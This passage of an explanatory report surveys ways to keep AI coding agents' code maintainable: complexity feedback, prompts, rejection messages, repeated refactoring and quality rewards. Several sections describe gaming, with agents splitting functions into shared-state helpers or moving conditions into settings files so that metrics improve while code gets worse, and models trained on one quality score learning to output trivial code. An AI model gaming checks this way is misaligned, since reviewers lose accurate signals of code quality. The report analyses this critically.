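| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.70 | −0.69 | −0.06 | −14% |

The drop in erosion is less impressive than it looks because erosion counts only functions with a complexity above 10. An agent that keeps every function within the feedback's limit of 6 scores 0 by definition, even if its code is hard to follow.

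The fourth column shows how much of the drop came from splitting functions. Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion as if every function with only one caller were part of that caller. For DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, 9% to 14% of the reduction remained. This check also undoes sensible splits, so it doesn't show that the rest was cosmetic. The total number of branches also fell by about 15% for these three models, which splitting can't explain. The researchers read the 20 largest reductions by DeepSeek and GLM and found that 17 had divided the code into named concepts that someone could test separately.

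The results were weaker elsewhere. In the rebuilt libraries, the total number of branches in DeepSeek's and GLM's code barely changed. In the existing projects, average erosion started at 0.33 and the measurements lowered it by only about 0.004, because most of the code was already there.

At the last SlopCodeBench checkpoint, where agents were building on several rounds of their own work, the share of hidden tests passed rose by 0.3 percentage points with the measurements, which is indistinguishable from no effect. If simpler code were easier for agents to extend, the measurements should have helped there. Chapados and colleagues suggest that the programs were too small for structure to matter. They may be right, but the benefit for larger programs is then still a prediction.

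Telling agents which changed lines their tests didn't run raised erosion on SlopCodeBench by about 0.06 when used alone. Combining this feedback with the complexity measurements kept erosion low, but in one analysis, the combination appeared to reduce correctness slightly.

### Asking for clean code at the start

A team could instead ask for good structure in the original prompt. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) compared its standard prompt with two others. The "anti-slop" prompt told agents to avoid heavy nesting, oversized functions, trivial wrappers, unusual defensive checks and large numbers of helpers. The planning prompt first told agents to plan, write a simple solution, make it correct and then refactor it, and then listed most of the same patterns to avoid.

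| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints fully solved | Checkpoints passing core tests | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 57.1% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Planning | 8.2% | 62.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 61.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
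| | Planning | 9.7% | 63.3% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 63.3% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Planning | 8.2% | 67.3% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Both prompts improved the structural scores of all three models, and the anti-slop prompt improved them more. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's erosion fell by more than half, to well below the human average of 0.34. But the model fully solved only 18 checkpoints with that prompt and 16 with the planning prompt, compared with 29 with neither.

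This loss may exaggerate the harm, because one early mistake rules out every later checkpoint in a problem and each row comes from a single run. All three models passed the core tests slightly more often with the planning prompt. The instruction to avoid unusual defensive checks may be one cause of the lost checkpoints, since the hidden tests include error handling.

With either prompt, the code started cleaner but in most cases still got worse with each extension. The only exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose scores improved between the first and last checkpoints. In Chapados and colleagues' trial, agents that got measurements after every turn kept erosion at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. Repeated feedback therefore seems better than one instruction at keeping a score down, although that trial used different models and set an explicit limit.

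### What a rejection message should contain

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested the wording of rejection messages with a system called VeriHarness. Two small models played 50 text games that required planning a short series of commands. In one game, a model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open. The system rejected the plan and sent one of four kinds of message. The model had up to four attempts.

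| Content of the message | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Games won by Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error | 14 | 8 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| Location, rejected command and valid commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, in labelled JSON fields | 36 | 29 |

Almost all of the gain came from listing valid commands, and the format hardly mattered. More attempts didn't make up for a poor error message. In a subset of 15 games, models that saw only the original error won no more games with eight attempts than with four.

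A complexity gate can only partly copy this. A text game has a short list of valid moves, but a function can have many good rewrites, and the gate can't list them. The closest it can come is to suggest a kind of repair. Reporting only a score is more like the second row of the table.

Wynter's experiment gives some evidence from real code. When a checker reported where a change broke a project rule and what the repair should achieve, the share of runs with a working repair rose from 26% to 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 46% to 90% for Sonnet 5.5 and from 45% to 93% for Fable 5.1. Without the checker, the agents had to find the violations themselves, so the gain combines better detection with better repair. Agents also usually edited a correct change when they reviewed it on their own, but left it alone when the checker had nothing to report.

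### Refactoring the same code again and again

If a gate requires only "more readable" code, an agent may keep revising it for longer than it should. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 refactor 230 Java snippets for readability five times in a row. They also tested versions of the snippets with meaningless names or without comments.

Most of the change came early. For code that started with meaningless names, the first round left only 31% of lines unchanged, while the fifth left 90% unchanged. The three versions of each snippet also became similar in structure, which suggests that the model's standard for readable code is fairly stable. In spot checks, its replacements for the meaningless names seemed appropriate.

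But the code also grew. The average snippet went from 3 functions to about 6 and from 56 lines of code to 73, and lost most of its inline comments. When the prompt asked specifically for better names, the model kept renaming things in every round, sometimes back and forth. A few refactorings broke the code. Peitek and colleagues did not ask programmers whether the results were easier to read, so the experiment shows that the model settles on a style but not whether that style is better. A gate with a fixed limit at least lets the agent stop once the code meets it.

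### Training models to write better code

Model developers can also use quality scores in training, so that the model writes better code from the start. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), for example, uses the linter Pylint's score out of 10 as a reward. However, a function that does nothing can score well because it contains little for a linter to flag. The review in *Beyond Passing Tests* found cases where models trained on a single quality score learned to produce trivial code.

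It also ran its own comparison of ten techniques, using the same number of model calls for each. The baseline was simple. The model wrote several versions of the code, and a ranking based partly on static-analysis warnings picked one. Two kinds of technique then clearly beat this baseline on warnings:

- **Feedback from a static analyser.** This removed over 60% of the maintainability warnings found in a single attempt. Compared with the baseline, however, cognitive complexity barely changed, and a model acting as judge rated the code 0.17 to 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale. Human ratings were also slightly lower, but the difference could be due to chance.
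- **Training on quality.** Three training methods on two Gemma 4 models left 2.5 to 6.7 fewer warnings per 1,000 lines than the baseline. Cognitive complexity showed no clear change, and human ratings rose by at most 0.07 points, which could also be chance.

These results support checking any score against an independent measure of quality. Better training might still work, since the experiment covered only two fairly weak models and mostly short programs. Across thirteen current models, those that solved more contest problems also had far fewer maintainability warnings (a correlation of −0.96), so general progress may help more than these techniques did. However, the thirteen include some much weaker models, and the correlation doesn't guarantee that each new leading model writes cleaner code than the last.

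### Better scores without better code

Suppose the shop calculates the total for an order like this:

```python
def order_total(order):
    total = order.subtotal
    if order.member:
        total = total - 5
    if order.voucher:
        total = total - 10
    if total < 50:
        total = total + 4
    if order.express:
        total = total + 6
    if order.gift:
        total = total + 3
    if order.abroad:
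        total = total + 12
    return total
```

The function has a cyclomatic complexity of 7, so a gate with a limit of 6 rejects it. The agent splits the function in two and stores the running total in the order, where both parts can change it.

```python
def order_total(order):
    order.total = order.subtotal
    apply_first_part(order)
    apply_second_part(order)
    return order.total

def apply_first_part(order):
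    if order.member:
        order.total = order.total - 5
    if order.voucher:
        order.total = order.total - 10
    if order.total < 50:
        order.total = order.total + 4

def apply_second_part(order):
    if order.express:
        order.total = order.total + 6
    if order.gift:
        order.total = order.total + 3
    if order.abroad:
        order.total = order.total + 12
```

The gate accepts this version, but it is harder to change safely. The names don't explain what the two parts do, and nothing in the code shows that their order matters. A £45 order with express delivery should cost £55, including a £4 charge for small orders. If someone swaps the two calls, the express charge raises the total to £51 before the test for small orders, so the customer isn't charged the £4.

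A better split returns values and leaves the order unchanged:

```python
def order_total(order):
    price = discounted_price(order)
    return price + charges(order, price)

def discounted_price(order):
    price = order.subtotal
    if order.member:
        price = price - 5
    if order.voucher:
        price = price - 10
    return price

def charges(order, price):
    total = 0
    if price < 50:
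        total = total + 4
    if order.express:
        total = total + 6
    if order.gift:
        total = total + 3
    if order.abroad:
        total = total + 12
    return total
```

Here a programmer can't call `charges` without a price, so the code itself shows which step comes first.

| Metric | One function | Split with shared state | Split that returns values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cyclomatic complexity | 7 | 4 | 5 |
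| Total cyclomatic complexity | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Highest cognitive complexity | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Highest ABC size | 9.2 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| Total DepDegree, measured within each function | 37 | 24 | 31 |
| Total information flow | 60 | 376 | 454 |
| Functions that set `order.total` | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The information-flow scores are based on the assumptions that `order_total` has one caller and that the order is one shared data structure, used only by functions that read or set its fields.

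The split that returns values doesn't score better than the split with shared state on any of the standard metrics. The shared-state split scores better even on DepDegree, because the links between its parts run through the order, and a tool that examines one function at a time can't follow them. If the tool followed the order through both helpers, it would find 39 links, more than in the original function. Information flow rises sharply after the shared-state split, but it rises even more after the split that returns values.

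The last row shows the problem directly. A gate could report when a change increases the number of functions that set the same field. An increase is only a warning sign, since some fields need to be set by several functions, but reporting it would give the agent something specific to fix.

The agent can also move branches out of the code. It could put each charge in a settings file, with entries such as `"when": "total < 50", "add": 4`, and write a short loop that applies them. The loop would have a low complexity score, but all six conditions would remain, their order would still matter, and a type checker couldn't read them. The month-name table is different because its entries contain no conditions and don't affect each other. A reviewer should treat a settings file full of conditions as code and ask for tests of each rule.

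An extra layer can hide calls in a similar way. If `complete_order` passed a list of its steps to a general function, `run_steps`, its ABC size would fall from 10 to 1. Someone looking for where the shop calculates tax would then find only a list entry. The steps would still depend on each other, and a tool that maps function calls might miss the connection.

### Whether models can make code simpler

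*Why LLMs can't make your code simpler* (Alvarez Vecino, 2026), an essay from the AI company Answer.AI, argues that better metrics can't solve this problem. It builds on a paper by the computer scientist Peter Naur, who held that a program is really its engineers' understanding of what it does and why, and that the code and documents record only part of that understanding. If so, no tool can measure the complexity that matters, because it is in people's heads.

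The essay describes two classes that send requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and share most of their code. Merging them reduces the number of lines and improves the Halstead volume and the Maintainability Index. But if the team expects to drop Anthropic next month, separate classes are better, because the team can then delete one file. The code doesn't contain that plan, which is a sound objection to any gate that requires every duplicate to be merged. But a team can often state such a plan in one sentence of a prompt. Alvarez Vecino accepts that context like this may help, but argues that it never captures all of the engineers' experience.

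A second example comes from Answer.AI's own billing system. The company replaced a mix of monthly subscriptions and credits with credits alone, which left about 300 lines of payment code. It then found that automatic top-ups didn't work with Indian cards. When Alvarez Vecino asked a model for a solution, it suggested going back to subscriptions or supporting both systems. The company decided that customers in India would have to top up by hand.

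This example shows that the largest simplifications can come from dropping a requirement. A refactoring agent shouldn't do that, because its task is to preserve the program's behaviour. The model's suggestion would have met the requirement as stated, and only the company could decide that a simpler system was worth the inconvenience to some of its customers.

The essay's title therefore claims too much. Agents have removed branches and split tangled functions into sensible parts without changing the requirements, and the limits on file and function length in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* also led to useful refactoring. Alvarez Vecino concedes that penalising complexity during training might help a little. The essay's argument is much stronger when a simplification depends on what customers need or what the team plans to build next, because the agent may be unable to learn that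 from the code.
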